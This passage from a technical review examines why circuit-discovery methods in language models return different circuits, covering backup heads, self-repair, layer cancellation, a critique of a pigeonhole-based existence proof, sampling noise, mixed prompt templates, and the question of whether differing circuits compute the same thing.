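It is unclear why models learn backups. One suggested cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours spare capacity. But McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model they had trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary. They speculate that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would also favour models that can cope with the loss, but they did not test this.

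Some compensation occurs without a backup component. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of a narrow task. They compared how much a head directly added to the correct token's logit with how much that logit fell when they replaced the head's output. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3. Compensation was common but incomplete, though it varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution.

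Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the compensation to the final normalization step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so this step divides by a smaller number and magnifies whatever remains, including the other heads' support for the right token.

This step also makes accuracy easier to preserve. Dividing every output direction by the same number changes the size of the right name's lead but rarely changes which name is ahead. A circuit can therefore get the answer right even if it gives the right name a much smaller lead than the full model does. Many more subsets of edges can produce a small lead than can reproduce the model's full output.

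### Layers that undo each other

Paths that cancel each other also produce extra faithful circuits, as in the XOR example, because a circuit can include both or neither.

Partial cancellation appears to be routine in many models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write in opposing directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not. The pattern develops during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

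Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer reverses some directions almost completely and strengthens others. They suggest that one layer produces several possible interpretations and the next suppresses the wrong ones, but they did not test this directly.

Doubling the strength of a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more. Removing the contribution ended the opposition, and in some early layers the next layer even wrote in the direction of the missing contribution. Ablating a layer therefore also changes the next one, and the net effect may be small even if both layers are important.

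Patrawala and colleagues did not find correction between layers in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the low overlaps in GPT-2 small. But it is a reason to expect many alternative circuits in newer models, where hardly anyone has looked for them. A repulsion search in a Llama or Qwen model could test this.

### The existence theorem

Chen, Jin and colleagues go further and argue that alternative circuits follow from the number of possible circuits. Their proof uses a coarse version of the computational graph, in which each attention head and each MLP block counts as one removable edge. This reduces the number of edges in GPT-2 small from 32,491 to 156.

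The proof first represents each edge as a list of numbers showing how much the edge changes each logit on each prompt. With N prompts and m logits, the list has D = N × m entries, or coordinates. If the edges' contributions add up, a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' lists. Finding two circuits with nearly the same effect is then a subset-sum problem, which requires finding two different sets of edges whose lists have nearly the same total.

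The pigeonhole principle supplies such a pair: if there are more objects than boxes, some box holds at least two. Consider circuits with exactly s edges. If no edge changes any logit by more than B, every coordinate of the total lies between −sB and sB. Dividing this range into bins of width δ gives at most

K = (2sB/δ + 1)^D

boxes, rounding 2sB/δ up to a whole number. If there are more than K circuits with s edges, two of them must fall into the same box, so their totals differ by at most δ in every coordinate.

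For example, suppose ten edges each add a whole number from 0 to 9 to a single logit. There are 252 ways to choose five of them but only 46 possible totals, from 0 to 45, so at least six of the choices must have the same total.

The margin is the difference between the highest logit and the second-highest. If the margin is at least γ and no logit changes by γ/2 or more, the top answer stays the same. With a margin of 2, for example, the highest logit can fall by 0.9 and the second-highest can rise by 0.9, and the first will still be higher by 0.2. Two circuits whose logits stay this close to the full model's therefore give the same top answers as the model.

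Finally, the proof must show that two of the matching circuits have little overlap. Two circuits of s edges that share t of them have a Jaccard overlap of t/(2s − t). For any given circuit, the proof counts how many others overlap with it by more than a chosen threshold τ. If a box contains more circuits than that count plus one, at least two of them must overlap by τ or less. By the theorem, then, there are two circuits with little overlap and the same accuracy as the full model.

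### Where the argument fails

The theorem assumes most of what it is meant to prove. One condition is that there are two sets of edges with little overlap and nearly equal contributions. Given such a pair, the theorem shows only that similar logits lead to equal answers. The pigeonhole argument is supposed to show when such a pair exists, so the result depends on whether that argument applies to real models.

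Even if the pigeonhole step succeeded, it would only show that the matching circuits are close to each other, not that they are faithful. Suppose P and Q have two neighbours that each add 0.5 to the score. The neighbours match perfectly as circuits, but both get the answer wrong. Chen, Jin and colleagues derive a bound on the distance between their two circuits, but the similar bound they then state on each circuit's distance from the full model does not follow from it. One of their assumptions does place every pruned circuit's logits within δ of the full model's, but read literally, this assumption makes every circuit faithful, even an empty one.

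The formula for a circuit's output has a related problem. It adds the contributions of the edges that the circuit keeps to the full model's logits. A circuit that keeps every edge should have the same output as the full model, so all the contributions would have to sum to about zero. Subtracting the contributions of the removed edges instead would avoid this. The pigeonhole step would still work, but it would not show that either circuit is close to the full model.

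The assumption that contributions add up is also doubtful for circuits this sparse. It is reasonable for small changes, but a sheaf removes about 97% of the model's edges. The assumption fails even for the toy model's OR gate, one of the simplest forms of redundancy. When both heads are active, the slope for each is zero, so the linear formula predicts that removing both changes nothing, but the output falls from 1 to 0.

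The counting condition rarely holds either. The coarse graph of GPT-2 small has 2^156 subsets of edges in total. With D coordinates and at least two bins per coordinate, there are at least 2^D boxes. At 157 coordinates, there are more boxes than subsets, so the argument no longer guarantees a match.

The proof reaches that limit with very little data. GPT-2 has about 50,000 logits, so a single prompt exceeds the limit if the proof tracks them all. If it tracks only the logits of the two names, 79 prompts are enough. The limit is lower for sparse circuits. A circuit with 3% of the edges would have about five, and there are 722 million ways to choose five edges from 156. Two bins per coordinate produce more boxes than that at 30 coordinates, or 15 prompts. In the ten-edge example, the proof fails even sooner, because two logits have 2,116 possible pairs of totals and there are still only 252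 choices.

Using the full graph of 32,491 edges helps only to a limited extent, because the circuits must also have little overlap. The condition for this is that the number of boxes is less than one divided by the chance that two random circuits overlap by more than τ. For circuits of 1,000 edges and an overlap of 5%, that chance is about one in 10^22. With two bins per coordinate, the limit is then about 74 coordinates, or 37 prompts with two logits each. A useful resolution would need many more bins, which would lower the limit further.

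This does not show that alternative circuits are rare. The proof gives no guarantee when the counting condition fails, but repulsion searches have still found pairs of circuits with little overlap. The theorem does not explain why those pairs exist.

### What counting can still explain

The counting argument works best for very small tasks. The XOR network in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* has 262,144 possible circuits but only four possible inputs. Four inputs allow only 16 patterns of answers, so at least 16,384 circuits must share the same pattern. Counting alone does not show that this pattern is XOR, since many broken circuits may give the same constant answer. Only testing the circuits, as Méloux's team did, can show whether it is.

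This may also be why wider networks have more equivalent circuits. Adding neurons multiplies the number of possible circuits, while the task still has the same four cases.

For a language model, the same reasoning is only an intuition about the test and doesn't guarantee anything about the model. Accuracy on IOI depends on only one comparison per prompt, so a great many subsets of edges could pass. Each additional prompt or logit that a circuit has to match should rule some of them out.

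The pigeonhole argument also applies only to the prompts used to build the lists. Two circuits that match on those prompts may disagree on others, and with so many possible circuits, some could pass a finite test by coincidence. Repeating a repulsion search with more and more prompts, and testing each circuit on new ones, would show how many of the alternatives had passed only by coincidence.

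## How much of the variation is sampling noise or a mixture of tasks?

Sampling noise or a mixture of tasks could make discovery runs return different circuits even if the model had only one circuit for the task, with no redundant paths. Most methods score each edge on a sample of prompts, and a new sample gives slightly different scores. The prompts may also call for different computations, even though the researcher treats them as one task.

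### Near-ties at the cut-off

The typical error of an edge's average score is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the score across prompts and n is the number of prompts. Using four times as many prompts therefore halves the error.

A small error matters most for edges near the cut-off. In this invented example, the method keeps the four edges with the highest scores.

| Edge | True average | First sample | Second sample |
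|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| F | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The first sample selects A, B, C and D, and the second selects A, B, E and F. The circuits share two of six edges, an overlap of 0.33, although no estimate is off by more than 0.02. If the effects are additive, the circuits would also be about equally faithful, since the first accounts for 1.93 of the total effect of 2.32 and the second for 1.89. Yet this model has a single mechanism with six edges, and the cut-off leaves two of them out of each circuit.

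To find out how much edge scores vary across prompts, Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small separately on each prompt and measured the exact effect. The standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean. For EAP's approximate scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

If edges C and D varied independently by these amounts, D would outrank C in about 25% of samples of 100 prompts if the standard deviation were half the mean, and in about 37% if it equalled the mean. With 10,000 prompts, the order would almost never change. Méloux and colleagues describe the signal-to-noise ratio of EAP scores as often below 1, but that ratio is for a single prompt. Averaging over 100 prompts makes it ten times as high, so edges with large effects are easy to identify, and the remaining uncertainty is mainly about edges with nearly equal scores.

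### Resampling the prompts

Researchers can estimate sampling noise with a bootstrap, drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement so that some appear several times and others not at all. For each model and task, Méloux and colleagues created 100 datasets this way, ran the whole discovery procedure on each, and compared the resulting EAP-IG circuits in pairs. They also tested newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

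| Task | Model | Bootstrap: overlap | Bootstrap: circuit error (mean ± standard deviation) | New data: overlap | Paraphrases: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 ± 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
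| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 ± 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 1.00 | not tested |

On each task, the bootstrap circuits varied much more in structure than in circuit error. The clearest case is GPT-2 small on IOI, where the circuits matched the model's answer on 89% of prompts. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.67 share about 80% of their edges. The same method found a 20-edge circuit without resampling, so about four edges would change from one sample to the next.

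The Llama results on IOI and agreement are weaker evidence because those circuits are mostly wrong and tiny. Without resampling, the IOI circuits had seven edges, so replacing one edge lowers the overlap to 0.75. The perfect overlap in the last row also means little, because that circuit was a single edge.

Overlap, averaged over models and tasks, was 0.56 for the bootstrap, 0.79 for new data and 0.80 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than the individual edges are to sampling noise. But new data from the same source should contain about as much sampling noise as bootstrap datasets of the same size. The gap between the bootstrap and new data suggests that the tests differed in some other way, perhaps in the number of prompts.

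They also argue that circuits generalize poorly to small changes in the data, because the bootstrap circuits had the highest average error. The IOI circuits in Llama-3.2-1B had an error of 0.66 under the bootstrap and only 0.15 with new data. However, the circuit found from the original dataset already had an error of 0.65, so resampling did not cause the high error.

In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between pairs of circuits sometimes clustered around several values. This could mean that the method switches between alternative circuits, or only that a few edges lie close to the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues accept both possibilities and distinguish instability from non-identifiability. Instability means that the result changes when the data or settings change, and more data may reduce it. Non-identifiability means that more than one circuit fits the evidence and criteria, even with unlimited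 data.

Sampling noise is not always large. Punzo and colleagues found stable animacy circuits. When they repeated the search on a smaller set of prompts shared by all four models, the resulting circuits still passed the 85% faithfulness threshold, and the ranking of edges stayed mostly the same.

### A score with less noise

If noise in the scores causes much of the disagreement, a better score should reduce it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested this with conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), a modified version of EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps. Let a_k be a number that the edge carries at step k, and let g_k be the slope of the performance measure with respect to it. The scores are

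EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0)/K · sum of g_k

CEAP: sum of g_k · (a_(k+1) − a_k),

where both sums run from k = 0 to K − 1, and an edge's total score adds up the results for all the numbers it carries. EAP-IG gives every slope the same weight. CEAP weights each slope by how far the edge's value moves during that step, which matters when the value changes at an uneven pace.

This invented example has two steps and two edges, R and S, whose effects on the output add together. The slope is constant within each step.

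| Edge | Value at start, middle and end | Slope in each step | EAP-IG score | CEAP score | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0, 0.9, 1 | 0.2, 2 | 1.10 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| S | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

EAP-IG ranks edge R above edge S, although patching S changes the output more. This happens because EAP-IG gives half the weight to the steep region, which R passes through only in a short final movement.

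CEAP approximates a quantity called conductance. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always gives the larger absolute score to the branch whose patching has the larger effect. They call this property additive order preservation and show that integrated gradients, the basis of EAP-IG, lacks it. The theorem does not cover edges that interact, such as the inputs to an OR gate.

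Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models on agreement, IOI and Greater-Than. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task and compared the four resulting circuits in pairs. They treated each sentence template separately. Within one IOI template, prompts differ only in their names, places and objects, so any difference between the samples' circuits comes from those words.

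Across circuit sizes, CEAP's overlap was higher than EAP-IG's or about the same, with comparable faithfulness. Both methods used 200 steps, far more than the five that usually suffice for EAP-IG, so the difference probably isn't due to using too few steps. This supports attributing some of the disagreement to the scoring method, although six comparisons among four samples give only a rough estimate of the improvement.

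### Prompts that use different circuits

A better score can't remove differences between prompts. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from various templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also depended on the template in IOI and in Pythia-160M.

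The agreement templates pose different problems, which may explain the two groups. After "The guard from the towns", the verb has to agree with the first noun, so the model must carry information from an earlier position to the last one. After "The guards that the farmer", the next verb agrees with the last noun, so the information is already at the last position. The two templates therefore probably don't use exactly the same edges.

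Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. The number of templates alone doesn't establish this, because they list 30 agreement templates, yet the circuits in GPT-2 small formed only two groups. The harder problem, which they also acknowledge, is that nobody has a principled way to predict which templates will share a circuit. Models trained to have few nonzero weights still used different circuits for different templates.

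Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, examined families of IOI prompts with a different method. ACC++ starts at the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards. At each attention head, it looks for the signals that make the head attend to a particular word. It needs only one pass through the model and no corrupted prompt. The prompts had 15 wordings and two name orders:

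- **ABBA:** "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- **BABA:** "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

In GPT-2 small, the circuits grouped cleanly by name order but not clearly by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed more groups, each small, that followed the wording. A prompt family that is uniform for one model may therefore be a mixture of tasks for another.

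The circuits for the two name orders in GPT-2 small still share components. Head 9.9, one of the heads that copy the right name to the output, appears in both but receives very different signals. In BABA prompts, four earlier heads mark the right name as the second item of a pair, and head 9.9 responds to that mark. In ABBA prompts, the right name comes first, so the head responds to more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.

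Their clustering also counts two circuits as different when the same edge carries a different signal in each, so it can separate circuits that an edge-level comparison would treat as similar. *Query Circuits* (2025) compared edges and found that the circuits for one IOI prompt and five paraphrases differed, but all shared a common part. Between 30% and 50% of the edges in these circuits also appeared in a circuit averaged over many prompts.

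Changing only the names may matter too. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, included IOI prompts with single letters in place of names. When they grouped the prompts by their EAP-IG scores for GPT-2 small, two of the four IOI groups consisted mainly of letter prompts. The circuit for one worked best on letter prompts, but the circuit for the other did not. The scores therefore depend on what the names look like, though it is less clear that the model uses a separate mechanism for letters.

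### Mixtures that pass as one circuit

Averaging hides such differences. Suppose an edge has an effect of 0.4 on every ABBA prompt and none on BABA prompts. In an equal mixture, its mean and standard deviation are both 0.2, even though its effect never varies within a template. In a sample with 60% ABBA prompts, its mean rises to 0.24, while an edge with the same effect only on BABA prompts has a mean of 0.16. A cut-off of 0.2 would then keep the first edge and remove the second. Some of the variation that Méloux and colleagues measured across prompts could therefore come from a mixture of templates.

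Fixing the proportions would make the average more stable, but the result would still be a blend. Rai and colleagues showed how well a blend can score by mixing two unrelated tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model recalls which object is in a named box. They kept the top 5% of edges from EAP-IG and scored the resulting circuit on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with every edge ablated.

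| Prompts used for discovery | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was at least as faithful on each task as the circuit made for that task alone. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A high faithfulness score is therefore not enough to conclude that a circuit represents one mechanism.

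Rai and colleagues then looked for mixtures within tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of words. For 136 pairs of variants across three models, they tested whether each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. Both circuits did for 43 pairs, only one did for 86 and neither did for seven.

The seven pairs are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. In a one-way transfer, one variant may need everything the other needs, plus something more. The test allowed for noise in the evaluation prompts, but each circuit came from a single set of 600 discovery prompts. A second circuit from the same variant would show how much of the difference comes from discovery noise.

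Overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to transfer, meaning whether each circuit worked on the other's prompts. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before discovery and finding one circuit per group. For the seven pairs that did not transfer, this grouping mostly separated the prompts of the two variants. In four pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random grouping also produced a boundary between the variants in two of the seven pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

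*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It averages the slopes over paraphrases of each prompt, on the assumption that paraphrases share a computation and differ only in noise. If the assumption holds, this should make the circuit less dependent on wording. If the model instead uses different mechanisms for different wordings, averaging will blend them.

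Bad scores on some prompts don't necessarily indicate a mixture of tasks, since Wu and colleagues found extreme scores even when each prompt had its own circuit. On one prompt, the circuit's faithfulness was about 20 away from the ideal value of 1. Such scores usually occur when the full model responds almost equally to the clean and corrupted prompts. The faithfulness formula then divides by a number close to zero, so a small absolute error produces a large error in the score.

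### What each explanation predicts

Sampling noise, mixed prompts and redundant paths can all lower the overlap between circuits, but they predict different results when researchers change the experiment.

| Change to the experiment | If the cause is sampling noise | If the cause is a mixture | If the cause is redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many more prompts | Circuits converge | Circuits converge on a blend if the proportions stay fixed | Searches can still find alternatives |
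| A less noisy score | Circuits agree more | Differences between templates remain | Searches can still find alternatives |
| Prompts from one template | Small samples still disagree | Differences between templates disappear | Searches can still find alternatives |
| Same prompts, new search seed | No new variation | No new variation | Circuits can differ |

The first prediction is largely untested, because Wu and colleagues used a fixed sample size of 1,000 prompts and the bootstrap by Méloux and colleagues does not show how overlap changes as the dataset grows. The CEAP results support the second prediction, since a better score sometimes raised overlap within a template. Wu and colleagues report that circuits within a template are highly similar in most cases, which supports the third prediction.

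Greater agreement between runs would not rule out redundancy, and it can come from a bias of the method. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks. For the same task, EAP-IG circuits had an overlap of only 0.23 with circuits from relevance patching, which replaces the slope with a different attribution signal.

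The seed experiments test redundancy more directly. Chen and colleagues kept the prompts fixed, so neither resampling nor shifting proportions of templates can explain the low overlap, although unnecessary edges still could. Their IOI prompts were an equal mixture of ABBA and BABA, so the experiments don't show whether one name order alone has as many alternative circuits. Running a repulsion search on a large set of ABBA prompts and testing the resulting circuits on new ABBA prompts would remove the mixture and much of the sampling noise.

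## Do structurally different circuits carry out the same computation?

Two circuits that share few edges could pass the same information between the same stages along different edges, or they could solve the task in unrelated ways. Equal faithfulness scores aren't enough to show that two circuits do the same thing, because "the same" can mean that they are right equally often, are right on the same prompts, or reach their answers through the same intermediate steps.

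The last of these can fail even when the other two hold. On IOI, one circuit might raise the score of the name that occurs once, while another lowers the score of the name that occurs twice. Both would output "Mary" every time, but they would compute it differently.

| Claim | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same accuracy | Score both circuits on the same kind of prompt | They may fail on different prompts |
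| Same answers | Compare them prompt by prompt and correct for chance | Different steps can lead to the same answers |
| Same computation | Copy intermediate activations from one circuit into the other and check the effect on the output | Several algorithms may predict the same effect |

Even the last test may not single out an algorithm, since Méloux and colleagues found several that fitted the same small network.

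### Rare words and common words

Makou and colleagues made the most thorough comparison so far, using the copying task, in which the model has to repeat the word that followed a five-word sequence earlier in the prompt. The task stays the same whatever words are used, so the researchers could vary them freely. They counted how often each word occurs in the Pile, the training text of EleutherAI's Pythia models, and built four frequency bands, centred on about 2 to 100 occurrences per million tokens. Each band had 703 lowercase words, with the same mix of word lengths. A fifth, control condition sampled words from all four bands according to their frequency.

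For each condition they made three draws, each with newly sampled words and 1,500 new prompts, 225 of them reserved for testing. They ran ACDC on every draw in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. They counted a circuit's answer as correct only if it ranked the target above every other token in the vocabulary, so guessing would score close to zero.

| Model | Prompts ACDC used | Average circuit accuracy | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on another draw ÷ accuracy on own draw |
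|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 256 | 0.42 | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.990 |
| Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.92 | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.998 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 0.96 | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-1B | 96 | 0.93 | 0.478 | 0.465 | 1.004 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64 | 0.88 | 0.385 | 0.366 | 1.017 |

The frequency band has a small but detectable effect on circuit structure. Circuits from the same band overlap by only 0.013 to 0.032 more than circuits from different bands, so most of the variation occurs between draws of the same kind of prompt. Overlap falls as models grow, though part of the decline may be sampling noise, since ACDC used a quarter as many prompts in the largest model as in the two smallest.

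The last column supports the claim of equal accuracy. A circuit found on one draw does about as well on new prompts with other words from the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band share only a little over half their edges on average, yet neither is specific to the words on which ACDC found it.

### Testing circuits on other bands

On average, circuits lost only 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points when tested outside the condition they were found in, which suggests that rare words don't have a mechanism of their own. If they did, circuits found on common words should fail on them. In the same comparison, EAP-IG circuits lost at most 4.6 points at any circuit size.

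Makou and colleagues also report a measure called transfer efficiency. They start with the edges found in all five conditions, add a band's specific edges, and record how much accuracy rises on that band and on the others. Transfer efficiency is

average gain on the other conditions / gain on the same condition.

An efficiency of 100% means the added edges help equally everywhere, and an efficiency near 0% means they help only where ACDC found them. In Pythia-1.4B, the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, for an efficiency of 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by 0.010. Across the five models, efficiency ranged from 81% to 97%.

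These transfer efficiency percentages probably add little to the plain accuracy figures. Makou and colleagues define the added edges as those found in one condition only. But in every model the gain on the same band equals the entire gap between the common edges and the complete circuit, and they report elsewhere that edges unique to one condition add almost nothing. The test therefore seems to have added every remaining edge of the band's circuit. Most of the gain would then come from edges that several bands share, since edges found in at least three conditions close nearly the whole gap. Such edges are likely to help on several bands.

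The averages also hide a larger difference in one direction. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on prompts from the two rarer bands, compared with about 83% for circuits found on those rarer bands. There was no loss in the opposite direction. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits have about 20% more edges and contain much of what the common-word circuits use. That explanation is compatible with a single mechanism, parts of which are missing from the common-word circuits, but the circuits are still not fully interchangeable in the largest model.

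Results from other ablations leave it unclear whether the small average advantage on a circuit's own band is real. The advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but the circuits of the three largest models then got fewer than 1% of prompts right, which left almost nothing to compare. It was not statistically significant under mean ablation, but its estimated size in those three models was two to four times as large as under resampling. Makou and colleagues calculate that their main test had an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could easily miss smaller ones.

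Good transfer is evidence against a mechanism reserved for rare words, but not against two general mechanisms. Two parallel circuits that each copy any word by a different method would both transfer perfectly to every band.

### Agreement on individual prompts

Two circuits with equal accuracy may get different prompts wrong. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were either both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts.

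Circuits this accurate would agree about that often by chance. If two circuits are each right on a proportion a of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they agree on a² + (1 − a)² of them, which is 79% at Pythia-1.4B's average accuracy of 0.879 and 93% at Pythia-410M's 0.964.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

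Suppose two circuits each get 90 of 100 prompts right. If their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 82 prompts, which gives a kappa of 0. If they fail on the same ten prompts, they agree on all 100 and kappa is 1.

Makou and colleagues report a kappa near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. They conclude that errors vary from one discovery run to the next and don't follow word frequency. But it is odd that circuits from the same band agree less than circuits from different bands.

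The test prompts may explain it. Two circuits from the same band always come from different draws, which have different test prompts. If the comparison matched prompts by their position in each test set, it would pair unrelated prompts, and kappa would be near zero even for identical circuits. Circuits from different bands can come from the same draw and so be tested on the same prompts. If prompts were matched by position, only the range of 0.15 to 0.27 is informative, and it indicates weak agreement between circuits on which prompts are hard.

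Two circuits can carry out the same computation even if their errors overlap only weakly. A circuit with 96% accuracy fails on about nine of 225 test prompts, and many of these failures may be narrow misses that a slightly different set of edges would correct.

### Copying activations between prompts

Accuracy and agreement concern only the output, so Makou and colleagues used interchange interventions to examine the steps before it. They ran a model on two prompts with different target words, copied the residual stream at the last position of a chosen layer from the second run into the first, and checked whether the model now gave the second prompt's target. In the four larger models, it did so in 96% to 99% of cases at the most effective layer. The success rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between prompt pairs from the same band and pairs from different bands.

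They present this as causal evidence that the model represents the bands interchangeably. It is weak evidence about circuits, because they intervened on the full model and did not transfer activations from one circuit to another.

The choice of layer weakens it further. In Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M, the most effective layer was the last one. After that layer, the model only normalizes the residual stream and converts it into logits, so copying the residual stream there amounts to copying the output. The intervention was bound to succeed on any prompt whose target the model already gets right. In Pythia-1B and 1.4B, two layers remained after the copied activation. The result shows that those two layers can use a nearly finished answer from any band, but the earlier layers could have produced that answer in more than one way.

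When Makou and colleagues moved the target to a position before the five-word sequence, Pythia-160M never produced it. In 94% of cases it predicted the word that had followed the sequence. The model seems to copy by one rule on such prompts, which is to repeat whatever came next. The attention heads in Pythia-1.4B also fit this rule, since all 25 heads that attend strongly from the last position to the target word have edges found in every condition.

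This is the best evidence for a common mechanism because it identifies parts with a known role in copying. The evidence is incomplete, since the same head can carry different signals in two circuits, as Franco and colleagues found for head 9.9 on IOI.

One internal difference between bands was the depth at which the model's answer settled. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to earlier layers, which gives a provisional answer at each depth. This answer settled later for rare words than for common ones, by about 6% of the model's depth in Pythia-70M and 29%, or seven layers, in Pythia-1.4B. Restricting a model to one of its circuits barely changed when the answer settled, so the delay comes from the model rather than the circuit search. Makou and colleagues don't know what causes it.

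The second difference concerns token positions. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all positions together, so it can't separate two circuits that use the same edge at different places in the prompt. Makou and colleagues calculated how the importance of each shared edge was spread over the five repeated words. The profiles were very similar, with a tiny but statistically clear drop in similarity between bands compared with within them. Testing whether this difference affects accuracy would require circuits whose edges are chosen separately at each position.

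### A task with two known mechanisms

A failure to find separate mechanisms means little unless the tests can detect them, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task that requires two mechanisms. Each prompt starts with one of two cues. With one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the last token and output the token that followed it. With the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and output the fixed partner it memorized for the last token during training.

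Seven of the ten models learned both rules. The researchers then ablated groups of components in layers 1 to 3 to see whether the rules used different components. In one model, ablating the attention heads reduced accuracy on the copying rule from 100% to 0% and left the memorized rule intact. Ablating the MLP blocks reduced accuracy on the memorized rule to 20% and left copying at 99%. By this test, the two rules used different components in six of the seven models. In the seventh, the memorized rule also relied on attention.

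The researchers ran the same circuit search and transfer tests in those six. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly between draws. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −6%, so edges specific to one rule were slightly harmful to the other.

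The control shows that the tests can detect a large difference, but it is an easy case. The researchers included only models in which one rule depended on attention and the other on MLP blocks. The two rules also require different answers to the same tokens, so a circuit for one rule has to fail on the other. Language models may contain two mechanisms that give the same answer to every prompt, and a transfer test would not distinguish them. For a more relevant control, researchers could train a model with two independent mechanisms that produce the same answer, confirm that each works alone, and check whether the tests can distinguish their circuits.

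### Subject–verb agreement

Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparison on prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", where the model has to prefer "are" to "is". The verb must agree with the first noun, and the second noun always differs from the first in grammatical number. They could match only three frequency bands for word length. The circuits were small, averaging from 30 edges in Pythia-70M to 386 in Pythia-1.4B.

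Across the three matched bands, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. Circuits did better on their own band by 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, but the advantage was statistically significant only in Pythia-410M. In four of the five models, common-word circuits did better on rare words than rare-word circuits did on common words. This suggests that the opposite pattern on the copying task was not a general effect of word frequency.

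The replication extends the accuracy result to a grammatical task but does not test intermediate steps, because Makou and colleagues did not repeat the interchange interventions. They also found that circuit structure varies slightly between repeated runs of ACDC with identical seeds, even though the algorithm draws no random numbers. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, repeated runs produced circuits of 405 and 429 edges.

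Makou and colleagues separate three possible reasons for differences between circuits: an unstable search, several minimal subgraphs that do the same job, and several independent pathways in the model. They consider their results direct evidence for the first two and only consistent with the third. Since the results don't rule out independent pathways, the "one mechanism" in their title goes beyond what their tests establish.

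### Mahale's opposite conclusion

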